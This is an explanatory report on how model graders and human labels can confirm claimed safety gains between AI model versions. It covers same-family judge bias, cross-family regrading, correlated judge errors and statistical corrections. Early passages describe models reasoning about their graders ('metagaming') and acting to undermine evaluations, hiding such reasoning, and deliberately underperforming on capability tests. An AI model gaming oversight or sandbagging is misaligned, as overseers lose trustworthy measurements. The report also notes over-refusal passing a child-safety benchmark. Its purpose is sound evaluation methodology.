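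The experiment used coding tasks, so it doesn't show that Astra grades dishonestly. Many of the tasks were ones a model might reasonably object to, such as teaching other models to evade monitors, and a model is less likely to object to checking a transcript for lies. But the possible effect is large enough to be worth measuring. If a grader's sensitivity fell in the same proportion, it would drop from 90% to about 56%. A developer who replaced Sol with Astra as the grader between two releases could then see measured failures fall by more than a third without any change in the model tested.

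Anthropic tested whether a grader favours transcripts with Claude's name on them. A developer could run a similar test by giving the grader the same transcripts twice, described once as a safety audit and once as a routine review of customer service, to see whether it catches fewer known faults under the first description.

The tested model may also reason about the grader. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for cases where a model's written reasoning turns to how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. It reserves "oversight gaming" for cases where the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the result is meant to show. OpenAI can measure only the metagaming that a model writes down, and the Astra card reports that the model has become better at controlling what it writes. A fall in visible metagaming between versions could therefore mean that the model thinks about its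 grader less, or that it writes about the grader less.

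## Regrading by other families' models and by outside evaluators

Having a different grader score the same outputs can show whether a score depends on the grader. If the gap between two models remains, favouritism by the first grader is less likely to explain it. Most published cases compare models from different developers rather than successive versions of one model, so they are better evidence about whether a model beats a rival than about whether it improved on its predecessor.

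### Political even-handedness

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of whether a model treats opposing political requests alike. It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two responses in each pair showed similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Sonnet 4.5 itself 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The Claude grader thus scored two competitors slightly above both Claude models and two clearly below them.

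GPT-5 regraded a sample of 250 prompts with the same rubric. It agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of verdicts about even-handedness, while Opus 4.1, from Sonnet's own family, agreed on 94%. Human graders in a similar test agreed with one another 85% of the time.

Much of the 92% agreement could arise by chance, because most pairs pass. The six scores average about 90%, and two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time. If GPT-5 passed about as many pairs as Sonnet did when grading, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.56. The graders also disagreed on 8% of verdicts, which is more than the five-point gap between GPT-5's and Sonnet 4.5's own scores, so their agreement can't by itself confirm that Sonnet is more even-handed.

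The largest gap between the graders was on Llama 4, and an appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* explains it. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one response was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, for instance because it only said that the issue is complex. It also passed some pairs in which both responses were helpful but one was clearly more persuasive. Claude graded both kinds as failures. Claude's verdicts fit Anthropic's description of the test better, but that may be because Anthropic trained Claude towards the same idea of even-handedness. How far Llama 4 trails therefore depends on how strictly the grader applies the rubric.

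Part of the agreement between Claude and GPT-5 on another measure, whether a response acknowledges opposing views, arose because Anthropic changed the cutoff for Claude's grades. These grades are probabilities, and Anthropic normally counted anything above 0.5 as a yes. It lowered the cutoff to 0.1 for this measure so that Claude's results would match GPT-5's more closely. This is a reasonable way to put two graders on one scale, but it means the closer match is not independent evidence that either is right. The cutoff for even-handedness stayed at 0.5.

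### Three judges for one factual test

Google's FACTS Grounding test, in which answers must follow a supplied document, used judges from three families from the start. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that models generally rated their own outputs higher, by 3.23% on average. It gives no figure for each judge, but its published scores allow an estimate. The table shows the share of answers that each judge accepted, averaged over the public and private halves of the test.

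| Model tested | Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge | GPT-4o as judge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 91.1% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90.1% | 79.4% | 87.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.0% | 74.6% | 83.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.4% | 73.3% | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o | 87.4% | 73.8% | 78.3% |
| Average of all nine models tested | 83.8% | 68.1% | 77.5% |

GPT-4o was by far the strictest judge, so comparing raw scores would hide any favouritism it showed. It is fairer to compare how far each judge placed a model above that judge's own average. GPT-4o placed itself 5.7 points above its average, while the other two judges placed it 2.2 points above theirs, a difference of about 3.5 points. The same calculation gives a difference of 2.6 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and none for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These figures are rough because each underlying score has a margin of error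 of two to three points.

Lifts of that size changed little besides the order of closely ranked models. All three judges put the two Gemini Flash models in the top two places. But GPT-4o ranked itself above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude ranked itself above Gemini 1.5 Pro, while the other two judges disagreed in each case. Switching the judge from GPT-4o to Gemini 1.5 Pro between two releases would create a much larger error, because it would raise the average score by nearly 16 points.

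*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports a similar result on a test for unsupported claims. Judges from the GPT and Llama families both found the fewest unsupported answers in Gemini 2.0 Flash's output. When Gemini 2.0 Flash was the judge, it ranked itself second, finding 31 unsupported answers in its own output and 29 in that of OpenAI's o3-mini-high.

Using several families doesn't make the judges accurate. In December 2025, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) replaced the three FACTS Grounding judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, after checking them against human ratings of 320 answers. The published figures imply that GPT-5 caught about 68% of the answers that people considered unfaithful to the document and wrongly flagged 27% of the faithful ones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 49% and wrongly flagged 17%. Both judges matched the human ratings less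 often than a rule that accepted every answer would have. Youden's J, the first rate minus the second, is about 0.40 for GPT-5 and 0.32 for Gemini, so if those rates held for two versions of a model, a real ten-point improvement would appear as one of less than four points.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* also reports a same-family gain that a regrade partly confirmed. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only judge, Gemini 3 Pro got 76.4% of short factual questions right from memory, and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 63.2%. The researchers had also tried a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Grok 4, and they report that it produced the same rankings and relative trends.

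This gain is easier to believe than most, mainly because the judge had an answer key that three human annotators had checked. But the size of a gap can change even when the ranking stays the same, and Gemini still supplied a third of the panel's grades. The choice of questions could also favour the Gemini family. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the candidate answers with access to a search engine, and the researchers kept only questions for which it had found an answer supported by Wikipedia.

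### Child safety, with parents as the standard

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to 500 prompts that pose a risk to children. Some are written as if by a child who is becoming dependent on a chatbot, and others as if by an adult who wants help deceiving a child. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each response from 1 to 5, and a weighted average of 1.7 or more counted as a failure.

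Parents also labelled responses as acceptable or unacceptable. The panel agreed with them at a kappa of 0.55, slightly above the 0.52 between two parents who judged the same responses, though the second figure comes from only 30 prompts. The researchers gave Opus 70% of the panel's weight, GPT-5.4 25% and Gemini 5%. With equal weights, kappa was 0.50. The main text calls the parents' labels held out, but an appendix describes choosing the weights by how well the panel matched the calibration labels, so some of the improvement may come from tuning.

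The weighting makes one tested model's own verdicts count for most of its score, so the researchers checked for favouritism. They first recalculated the failure rates with each judge alone and with equal weights, and found no strong tendency for judges to favour their own family. They then fitted a regression to 7,489 individual verdicts, allowing for how strict each judge was and how often each model failed. This did show some leniency, with the odds that a judge would fail a response about 30% lower when the response came from the judge's own family. A response with an even chance of failing under an unrelated judge would have about a 41% chance under a related one.

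The regression appears to cover five tested models, three of which were also the judges. If so, it measures how judges treat their own answers, and they could be more or less lenient towards a sibling or successor. It also includes no human verdicts, so it can't separate favouritism from a blind spot that makes a model give a bad answer and then approve it.

That leniency is far too small to explain the main ranking. Opus 4.6 failed on 7.0% of prompts and GPT-5.4 on 58.0%, and Opus remained among the safer models when the researchers removed it from the grading panel.

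Two of the results compare an older and a newer model from the same family. The failure rate fell from 58.0% for GPT-5.4 to 21.7% for GPT-5.5, and this is one of the better-supported gains in this literature because three-quarters of the panel's voting weight came from outside the GPT family. The Claude result is weaker. The failure rate fell from 7.0% for Opus 4.6 to 2.3% for the newer Claude Fable 5, or from about 35 prompts to 12, and Opus 4.6 itself held 70% of the voting weight. The human labels covered five of the seven models that the benchmark ranks at most, so for at least two models no human checked the panel's verdicts on their answers.

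The benchmark also doesn't discourage needless refusals. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues found that a dummy model that always replied "Sorry, I cannot help with that request" passed 99.9% of the time. Regrading with other judges wouldn't show whether a gain came from better judgment or from more refusals, since every judge would apply the same rule.

### Two developers test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's released models. OpenAI's report, *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (2025), compares Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four OpenAI models.

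Anthropic's tests found that OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3, were robust in many difficult scenarios, which matched OpenAI's internal findings. They also found weaknesses in how OpenAI's models handled flattery and requests for harmful help, both of which OpenAI was already working on. The tests covered some behaviour outside OpenAI's usual benchmarks, such as whether a model would report wrongdoing on its own initiative.

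OpenAI's tests showed why a single truthfulness score can mislead. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in its tests for made-up facts, so they made fewer false statements, but their accuracy was still low when they did answer. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made up more facts. A developer that counted only false statements would prefer Claude, but might not if it counted only correct answers.

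The Claude models were generally less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. In one scenario, however, they performed about as well as o3 once OpenAI allowed for errors by its automatic grader, which had made Claude look less safe than it was. The cause could have been family preference or just Claude's unfamiliar way of wording refusals. Without the correction, the score would have supported a false claim that o3 was more resistant in that scenario.

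The companies exchanged models, not transcripts, so the exercise was not strictly a regrade. OpenAI used its own tests and graders on both companies' models. Anthropic used automated agents similar to those it later released as Petri, an open-source auditing tool. Differences between the two companies' results could come from the prompts, the settings or the grader. In one test, OpenAI replayed conversations that human testers had designed to break OpenAI's models. Claude did well, which OpenAI had expected because the attacks targeted weaknesses in different models.

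Agreement between the two companies' tests is more informative, because if both show the same strength in a model, neither company's grader can have produced the result alone. But this check depends on the companies' cooperation. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools in the month the results came out, over an alleged breach of its terms of service.

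### Changing the judge in an open audit

Petri lets outsiders run an audit much like the ones in Anthropic's system cards, with one model as the auditor and another as the judge. In a pilot with 14 models and 111 scenarios, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score for misaligned behaviour, slightly below GPT-5's. Anthropic called the results very provisional. A judge's modest preference for its own model family could also create a gap that small, as the FACTS scores show.

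Anyone can now test for that, because users of Petri choose the judge, auditor and tested model separately, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. Meridian Labs runs the current version with a team from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. The examples in the documentation use Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 as auditor and GPT-5 mini as the tested model. A user who keeps that judge and auditor but tests a Claude model is doing same-family grading, even with no connection to Anthropic. The UK AISI used an early version of Petri to build tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so outside evaluators can still depend on the developer's tools.

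A user can isolate the judge's effect by having two judges score the transcripts from one run. If the user reran the whole audit with a new judge, the auditor would improvise new conversations, and the scores would differ partly by chance. The judge cites particular messages to justify each score, so a person can more quickly check why two judges disagree. Without that check, the user learns how much the result depends on the judge but not which judge is right.

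### Why judges from different families agree when they are wrong

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent the judgments of models from different families are. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority verdict of 100 people.

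The calculation starts from the correlation between judges' errors, where 0 means that one judge's mistakes give no information about another's and 1 means that they always make mistakes on the same items. If k judges have an average correlation of φ, then averaging their votes reduces random error only as much as averaging this many independent votes would:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation between the nine judges was 0.391, so together they were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation would raise that number toward a limit of 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

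The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member on 71.8%. If the judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have been right on about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would almost never all agree on a wrong answer. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected with independent errors.

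These items were deliberately varied in difficulty, and the 100 people were closely divided on some. When nine models side with a large minority of people, the method counts nine errors, although the "correct" answer is debatable. This explains only part of the result, because the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli got a similar figure, 2.0, on paired answers where the better one was known, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

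Choosing judges from different families only slightly reduced the correlation between their errors, from about 0.44 for two judges in the same family to 0.39. The three most similar pairs all combined judges from different families, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. A second study, *SynthAVE* (2026), found a larger family effect. It used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels for online shops, and the correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. At those correlations, three judges from one family count for about as much as 1.5 independent votes, and three from different families about 1.8. The *SynthAVE* panel still outperformed all of its members, so panels can be worth using even when their members' errors overlap.

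Both studies measure how similar the judges are to one another. For a safety claim, the judge's similarity to the model it grades matters more, and Goel and colleagues measured this. Their measure subtracts the agreement expected from each model's accuracy, much as kappa does. It also distinguishes models that give the same wrong answer from models that give different wrong answers, and accounts for each model's confidence.

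Judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. The correlation between similarity and score was 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. A developer could use the same method to choose a held-out judge, by giving several candidates a test with an answer key and picking an accurate one whose mistakes overlap least with those of the models it will grade.

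A new version may also share more blind spots with an outside judge than its predecessor did, because models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. The judge would then catch a smaller share of the new version's failures, and its grades could show a gain that never happened, even though the judge comes from another family and had no part in training.

Regrading by another family is therefore more useful for disproving a gain than for proving one. If the gain disappears under an outside judge, the claim needs more evidence. If it survives, favouritism is a less likely explanation, but errors common to most current models remain just as likely. Regrading matters most when two models are close, as Awuni and colleagues' results for balanced panels also suggest.

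### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators usually use a model through the same interface as customers, and often only after release. A developer could instead embed evaluators from an organisation such as METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI models, and give them access to its internal systems while it tests a model.

For grading, the main benefit of an embedded evaluator would be access to the evidence behind a score. The evaluator could read transcripts too sensitive to send to a competitor. They could see the judge's full instructions, find out whether the judge had written any of the tested model's training data, and ask how many candidate versions the company had scored before choosing one. They could also rerun the judge on the old and new versions' transcripts, changing only one thing, such as the cutoff.

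A developer could use a judge from another family without sending any data outside the company, by running a model with downloadable weights on its own computers. That would remove the confidentiality objection to outside judges. However, the downloadable model might be weaker than the developer's own, and a weaker judge may miss failures that a same-family judge would catch.

Giving outside evaluators access does not make their verdict independent. Evaluators who read only the transcripts that the company's judge has flagged won't find the failures it missed. If they use the company's model to search or summarise the transcripts, its blind spots affect their results too. They may also adopt the company's view of what counts as a failure, particularly if they work from its rubric and discuss borderline cases with its staff. The company can also limit what outsiders learn from the evaluators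 if it controls what they may see or publish.

Time also limits outside evaluators, since one person would need months to read all the transcripts from a large audit. An evaluator with only a week would learn the most about a claimed gain by randomly sampling transcripts from both model versions, including ones the judge passed, and grading each without knowing which version produced it or how the judge scored it.

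## What would confirm a reported gain

Suppose a developer's grader scores 5,000 outputs from each of two versions of a model, and the measured failure rate falls from 22% to 16%. To confirm the gain, people need to read and label some of the same outputs and check whether the failure rate still falls. When failures are this common, a few hundred human labels per version can show whether a six-point gain is real, but a model that rarely fails can require thousands.

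### Settling the rules before grading

The team running the study should settle the rubric, the grader's instructions and the cutoff for a failure before it sees any scores. If it instead tries five unrelated ways of comparing two equally safe versions, each with a 5% chance of showing a false difference, there is about a 23% chance that at least one will show a difference. The team also needs new prompts, because if a company released the candidate that did best on one set, some of that success was probably luck that won't carry over to others.

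Both versions should answer the same new prompts under the same settings. The team should then remove model names and dates and shuffle the old and new outputs together. This matters for human reviewers as much as for model graders, since someone who knows which answers are new may expect them to be better.

Reviewers should label the old version's outputs again, even if labels exist from last year. *EuroExec* (2026), which used experts to assess how models handle executive decisions, warns that different evaluators would produce different numbers and that an organisation loses access to its experts over time. A developer who compares new labels with old ones could mistake a change of reviewers for a change in the model.

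Regrading with held-out judges should come next, because it costs little and can cast doubt on a gain before the developer pays human reviewers. A gain that survives still needs human labels, since judges from different families share many of their errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) skipped this regrading and drew all its agents and judges from one model family, so it could not separate the faults of model judges in general from the faults of that family. It describes a repeat with other families as the most valuable follow-up.

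### Checking what the grader passed

Human reviewers often read only the outputs a grader has flagged. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade 1,000 transcripts for signs that the model was refusing or deliberately doing badly in tests of dangerous capabilities. According to the passage quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, a researcher then reviewed every transcript that the grader had scored high enough. Reviewing only those transcripts can reveal false alarms but not how many cases the grader missed.

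Labeling a random sample of all the outputs, regardless of the grader's verdicts, solves this. In the example, suppose reviewers label 500 outputs from each version and find the following.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs that the grader flagged | 90 | 60 |
| Bad outputs that the grader passed | 10 | 40 |
| Acceptable outputs that the grader flagged | 20 | 20 |
| Acceptable outputs that the grader passed | 380 | 380 |
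| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| Specificity | 95% | 95% |

People judged 100 of the 500 outputs from each version to be bad, so the sample shows no gain. Reviewers who read only the flagged outputs would have confirmed 90 failures in the old version and 60 in the new one, and reported that failures fell by a third.

When failures are rare, a random sample contains few of them, so it makes sense to label a larger share of the flagged outputs. The team then has to weight the labels. If reviewers labeled 250 flagged and 250 passed outputs from the old version, they would find about 205 failures among the flagged outputs and 6 among the passed ones. Without weighting, the grader's sensitivity would appear to be 97%. But the grader flagged only 22% of all outputs, so each label on a passed output represents more than three times as many outputs as a label on a flagged one. Correct weighting brings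 the estimate back to about 90%.

### Two ways to correct a score

The labels also make it possible to correct the score on all 5,000 outputs, which gives a more precise answer than the 500 labels alone if the grader is good enough. Lee and colleagues recommend a method that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It solves the misclassification formula for the true failure rate:

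p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For the old version, the observed rate is 22%, so p = (0.22 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.17 / 0.85, or 20%. For the new version, p = (0.16 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.11 / 0.55, which is also 20%.

Prediction-powered inference reaches the same answer without estimating sensitivity or specificity. It starts with the average machine grade on all the outputs and adds the average difference between the human and machine grades on the labelled ones:

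corrected rate = average machine grade + average of (human grade − machine grade)

In the old version's sample, the grader missed 10 failures and raised 20 false alarms, so the human failure rate was 10/500, or two points, below the machine's. The corrected rate is 22% − 2%, or 20%. In the new version's sample, the grader missed 40 failures and raised 20 false alarms, so the human rate was four points above the machine's. The corrected rate is 16% + 4%, also 20%.

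This method also works on rubric scores. A judge's average score for misaligned behaviour might fall from 1.8 for the old version to 1.4 for the new one. If people agreed with the judge on the old version's labelled transcripts but scored the new version's 0.3 points higher than the judge did, the gain would shrink from 0.4 points to 0.1.

Both corrections work even when the grader comes from the same family as the model it grades. Prediction-powered inference gives an estimate that is correct on average with any grader, including one that favours models from its own family, as long as the labelled outputs are a random sample of each version's outputs. A biased or inaccurate grader only makes the estimate less precise.

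### The interval around the difference

Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that allows for two kinds of chance: which outputs the grader happened to score, and which ones people happened to label. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the variance of the Rogan–Gladen estimate is

[q(1 − q)/n + p²·Se(1 − Se)/m_bad + (1 − p)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m_ok] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here n is the number of outputs the grader scored, and m_bad and m_ok are the numbers of outputs that people labelled bad and acceptable. Scoring more outputs by machine shrinks only the part that contains n. The rest depends on the human labels.

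The table compares four ways of analysing the example, treating the samples as independent.

| Method | Estimated fall in failures (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw machine scores | 6.0 | 4.5 to 7.5 |
| Human labels alone | 0.0 | −5.0 to 5.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.0 | −5.7 to 5.7 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.0 | −4.0 to 4.0 |

The raw scores give the narrowest interval but the wrong answer. Prediction-powered inference does better than the human labels alone, while Rogan–Gladen does slightly worse because it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which magnifies chance errors when the grader is weak. Lee and colleagues calculate that, when sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for their correction to give a more precise answer than the same human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from a chatbot comparison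 site was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

A tuned version of prediction-powered inference avoids this problem by giving the grader less weight when its verdicts predict people's poorly. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* on people's choices between Claude Opus 4 and three rival models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They used human labels for a tenth of the comparisons and repeated the analysis on 1,000 random splits. For three of the six combinations of judge and rival, the 90% interval from raw machine scores never contained the true win rate. The tuned method's intervals contained it about as often as they should, and were 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 points for Rogan–Gladen. With only 40 to 50 human labels in each analysis, even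 the 27-point interval was far too wide to confirm an ordinary gain.

Lee and colleagues show that Rogan–Gladen, unlike plain prediction-powered inference, remains valid when the labelled set and the test contain different shares of failures, as long as the grader's error rates are the same in both. A team that has to use labels from an older test, in which failures were more common, may therefore prefer Rogan–Gladen if it has good reason to think that the grader has the same error rates on the new outputs.

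### A separate correction for each version

Measuring the grader's error rates once, on the old version, and reusing them for every later version would save money on human labels, but in the example it would increase the false gain from six points to seven. With the old sensitivity of 90%, the new version's corrected rate is 0.11 / 0.85, or about 13%.

Fiedler found larger errors of this kind on the biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually five points ahead of Qwen 2.5, but both judges' raw scores put it about 12 points behind. Correcting both models with shared error rates widened that false gap to 22 points with one judge and 33 with the other, and the intervals firmly excluded the true difference. Separate prediction-powered corrections for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points, because the judges could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

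Correcting both models' scores with the same grader error rates can mislead even when the rates look similar for the two models. On mathematics questions the models were almost tied, and neither judge was detectably better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. The shared correction still put Gemma nine points behind with one judge and six with the other. Fiedler recommends that developers report the grader's sensitivity and specificity for each model, say whether the models share a correction, and make a weaker claim when the grader does badly on either model, rather than choose the correction that gives the most favourable result.

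A judge's error rates can also differ between kinds of output. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a method that includes these error rates in the estimate and can let them vary between groups of outputs. A safety test might group responses to requests about fraud separately from responses to requests about weapons. If a new version's failures then shifted from one group to the other, the shift would not distort the estimated total. Each group would need enough human labels of its own.

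### How many labels it takes

Researchers usually plan a study to have 80% power, meaning that it would detect a real gain of the expected size four times out of five. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of human labels needed for each version is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two true failure rates. To tell 20% from 15%, n = 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 900 labels per version. Because the size of the gain appears squared in the denominator, halving the gain roughly quadruples the number of labels.

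A grader reduces this number according to how well its verdicts correlate with people's. Dorner and colleagues prove that, if people label outputs at random, no unbiased method can stretch the human labels by more than a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the human and machine grades. With a correlation of 0.7, the factor is 1 / 0.51, or 1.96, so the 900 labels fall to about 460 at best. Reaching that limit requires an unlimited supply of machine-graded outputs.

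The same grader can greatly reduce the number of labels needed for a model that fails often but barely reduce it for a safe one. The table shows the formula's results for a grader with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity on both versions.

| True failure rate, old to new | Labels per version, people alone | Labels per version with the grader, at best |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 10% | 200 | 70 |
| 20% to 15% | 900 | 310 |
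| 2% to 1% | 2,300 | 1,900 |
| 1% to 0.5% | 4,700 | 4,200 |

When 20% of outputs are bad, this grader's verdicts correlate with people's at 0.82. When 1% are bad, the correlation falls to 0.36, because most of the grader's flags are false alarms. The grader is therefore least useful to developers of very safe models, who have the most to gain from cheap grading.

Giving both versions the same prompts can save more labeling. Some prompts are hard for any model, and comparing prompt by prompt removes that source of variation. If the versions fail on 20% and 15% of prompts, and both fail on the same 10%, about 460 prompts are enough without any grader, though reviewers would have to label both answers to each prompt. This saving and the grader's do not simply multiply, because the grader would have to predict the difference between the two answers, which is harder than predicting whether one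 is bad.

For a rare failure, labelling more of the flagged outputs also helps, but the number of passed outputs that reviewers label limits how precisely they can estimate the failure rate. If they read 500 passed outputs and find no failures, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.6% of passed outputs are bad. If a model is reported to fail 1% of the time, failures the grader missed could raise that rate by more than half. To lower the 0.6% bound to 0.1%, reviewers would need to label about 3,000 passed outputs and find no failures.

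### Why a weak judge saves at most half the labels

The judge in a same-family audit is often an older model than the one it tests. Dorner and colleagues prove a limit that likely applies in many such cases. If the judge agrees with people about which outputs are acceptable at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model produces acceptable outputs, then the squared correlation between human and machine grades can't exceed one half. In that case, using the judge can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, no matter how many outputs it scores.

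To correct the judge's score, people have to measure how often the judge makes mistakes. If those mistakes are as common as the failures being counted, this takes about as many labels as counting the failures directly.

Suppose a model fails on 100 of 1,000 outputs and the judge grades 100 of the 1,000 incorrectly. If the judge catches every failure and all its mistakes are false alarms, it reduces the number of human labels needed by up to 44%. If it misses 50 failures and raises 50 false alarms, the reduction is at most 20%. High agreement with people doesn't guarantee any reduction. If a model fails 1% of the time, a judge that flagged 1% of outputs at random would agree with people on 98% of them, but just as many human labels would be needed.

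The limit matters more as models become safer. A judge that agrees with people on 95% of outputs could reduce the number of labels needed by more than half when it grades a model that behaves acceptably 80% of the time, because the judge is more accurate than the model. It can't do this for a model that behaves acceptably 98% of the time, since that model is more accurate than the judge.

The reduction in human labels can exceed this limit if the judge's task is much easier than the tested model's, for instance because the judge has an answer key. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the tested model could in theory cut the number of labels needed to as little as a quarter. The limit also assumes that people label randomly chosen outputs, so concentrating on the flagged outputs can reduce the number further. But in Dorner and colleagues' main experiments, on general knowledge questions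 and chatbot comparisons, judges cut the number of labels needed by more than half only when leading models of the time graded a much weaker one. Stronger judges would do better at grading those older models, but a new release is usually close to the judge in ability.

### Who should do the labelling

Both corrections treat the human labels as the truth, so reviewers' mistakes affect the result just as a grader's do. Suppose each reviewer correctly labels about 90% of good outputs and 90% of bad ones. A true drop in the failure rate from 20% to 15% would then look like a drop from 26% to 22%, and detecting it would take about 1,800 labels per version instead of 900.

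Having three people label each output and taking the majority verdict improves accuracy if their mistakes are independent. The majority would be right 97% of the time, and the measured gain would be 4.7 points instead of 4. The third person only needs to label the 18% of outputs on which the first two disagree, so reaching the same verdicts takes an average of 2.2 labels per output instead of three.

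That still adds more work than it saves if the aim is only to detect the gain. The study would need about 1,100 outputs per version and 2,400 labels, compared with 1,800 outputs and 1,800 labels when one person labels each. A sensible compromise is to get one label for most outputs and several for a random subset. The subset shows how often reviewers disagree, which can't be measured with only one label per output.

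The third reviewer should work without seeing the first two verdicts, because a reviewer who has seen them may side with the more senior colleague. An expert with good sources can settle any remaining disagreement about factual errors. On questions of conduct, the team should keep every verdict rather than choose one.

Lay reviewers are a poor substitute for experts on hard questions of fact. Dorner and colleagues point out that their limit also applies to crowdworkers. If a crowd's majority vote is less accurate than the model it is checking, the crowd's labels can replace at most half of the expert labels. A model rewarded in training for pleasing human raters may also have learned to make its errors convincing, so reviewers need more time and better tools than those raters had.

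### When a model can stand in for a person

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) gives developers a way to decide whether a model could do some of this labelling. At least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out each person in turn and compares how closely that person and the model agree with the remaining people. The model beats the person left out if a statistical test shows that it agrees with the others at least as closely, within a set margin. It passes if it beats at least half of the people.

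The margin allows for the higher cost of human labels. It is 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts, so a model can replace an expert while doing somewhat worse than one. In nine of ten collections of human labels, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. But when six models rated the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer teenagers, all six passed on sensitivity and none passed on four of the other nine qualities. The qualities they failed on often required more emotional intelligence or understanding of context. A pass on one part of an ethics rubric is therefore weak evidence about the rest.

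A useless safety grader can also pass the basic test. Suppose three people label 100 outputs and all agree that the same five are bad, while the grader labels all 100 acceptable. It matches the people on 95 outputs and misses all five bad ones. The resulting gap of 0.05 is within even the strictest margin and, with 100 outputs, is small enough for the grader to pass. A safety team would need to use the modified version that Calderon and colleagues offer for cases where one label is much more common than the other.

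A newer test, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), avoids this problem by correcting for chance agreement. It repeatedly draws sets of human labels for each item, replaces one label in each set with the model's, and checks how much agreement falls. By default, the model passes if disagreement rises by no more than 10%. In the example with five bad outputs, replacing one of three people with the grader that passes everything would cut Krippendorff's alpha from 1 to about 0.48, so the grader would fail. The test also doesn't require the same people to label every item, so it suits large studies in which each reviewer sees only some of the outputs.

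Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 collections of labels. With a standard step-by-step reasoning prompt, models passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations, or 35%. With the best of five prompts for each combination, they passed in 47%. Some of that increase may come from choosing the prompt after seeing the results, so a team that tries several prompts should confirm the best one on new items. About 100 items were often enough. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when people barely agree with one another.

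A pass means the model labels about as well as a typical person from the group. It can still disagree with a smaller group of reviewers, so Omar and colleagues suggest testing each group separately when their views matter. For a claimed safety gain, the model should also pass separately on outputs from the old and new versions. A test on the old version alone would not detect a grader that is worse at spotting the new version's failures. Even a model that passes on both should replace only one of several reviewers, because the study still needs people to check whether the model's errors have changed.

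### The least evidence for each kind of claim

How much confirmation a developer needs depends on what it claims and how it trained the model. In every case, reviewers should not know which model wrote each output.

| Claim | Grading by models | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Safer than its predecessor | The same grader, rubric and cutoff for both versions; the grader may come from the same family | Samples from both versions, including outputs the grader passed; a separate correction for each; an interval for the difference that excludes zero |
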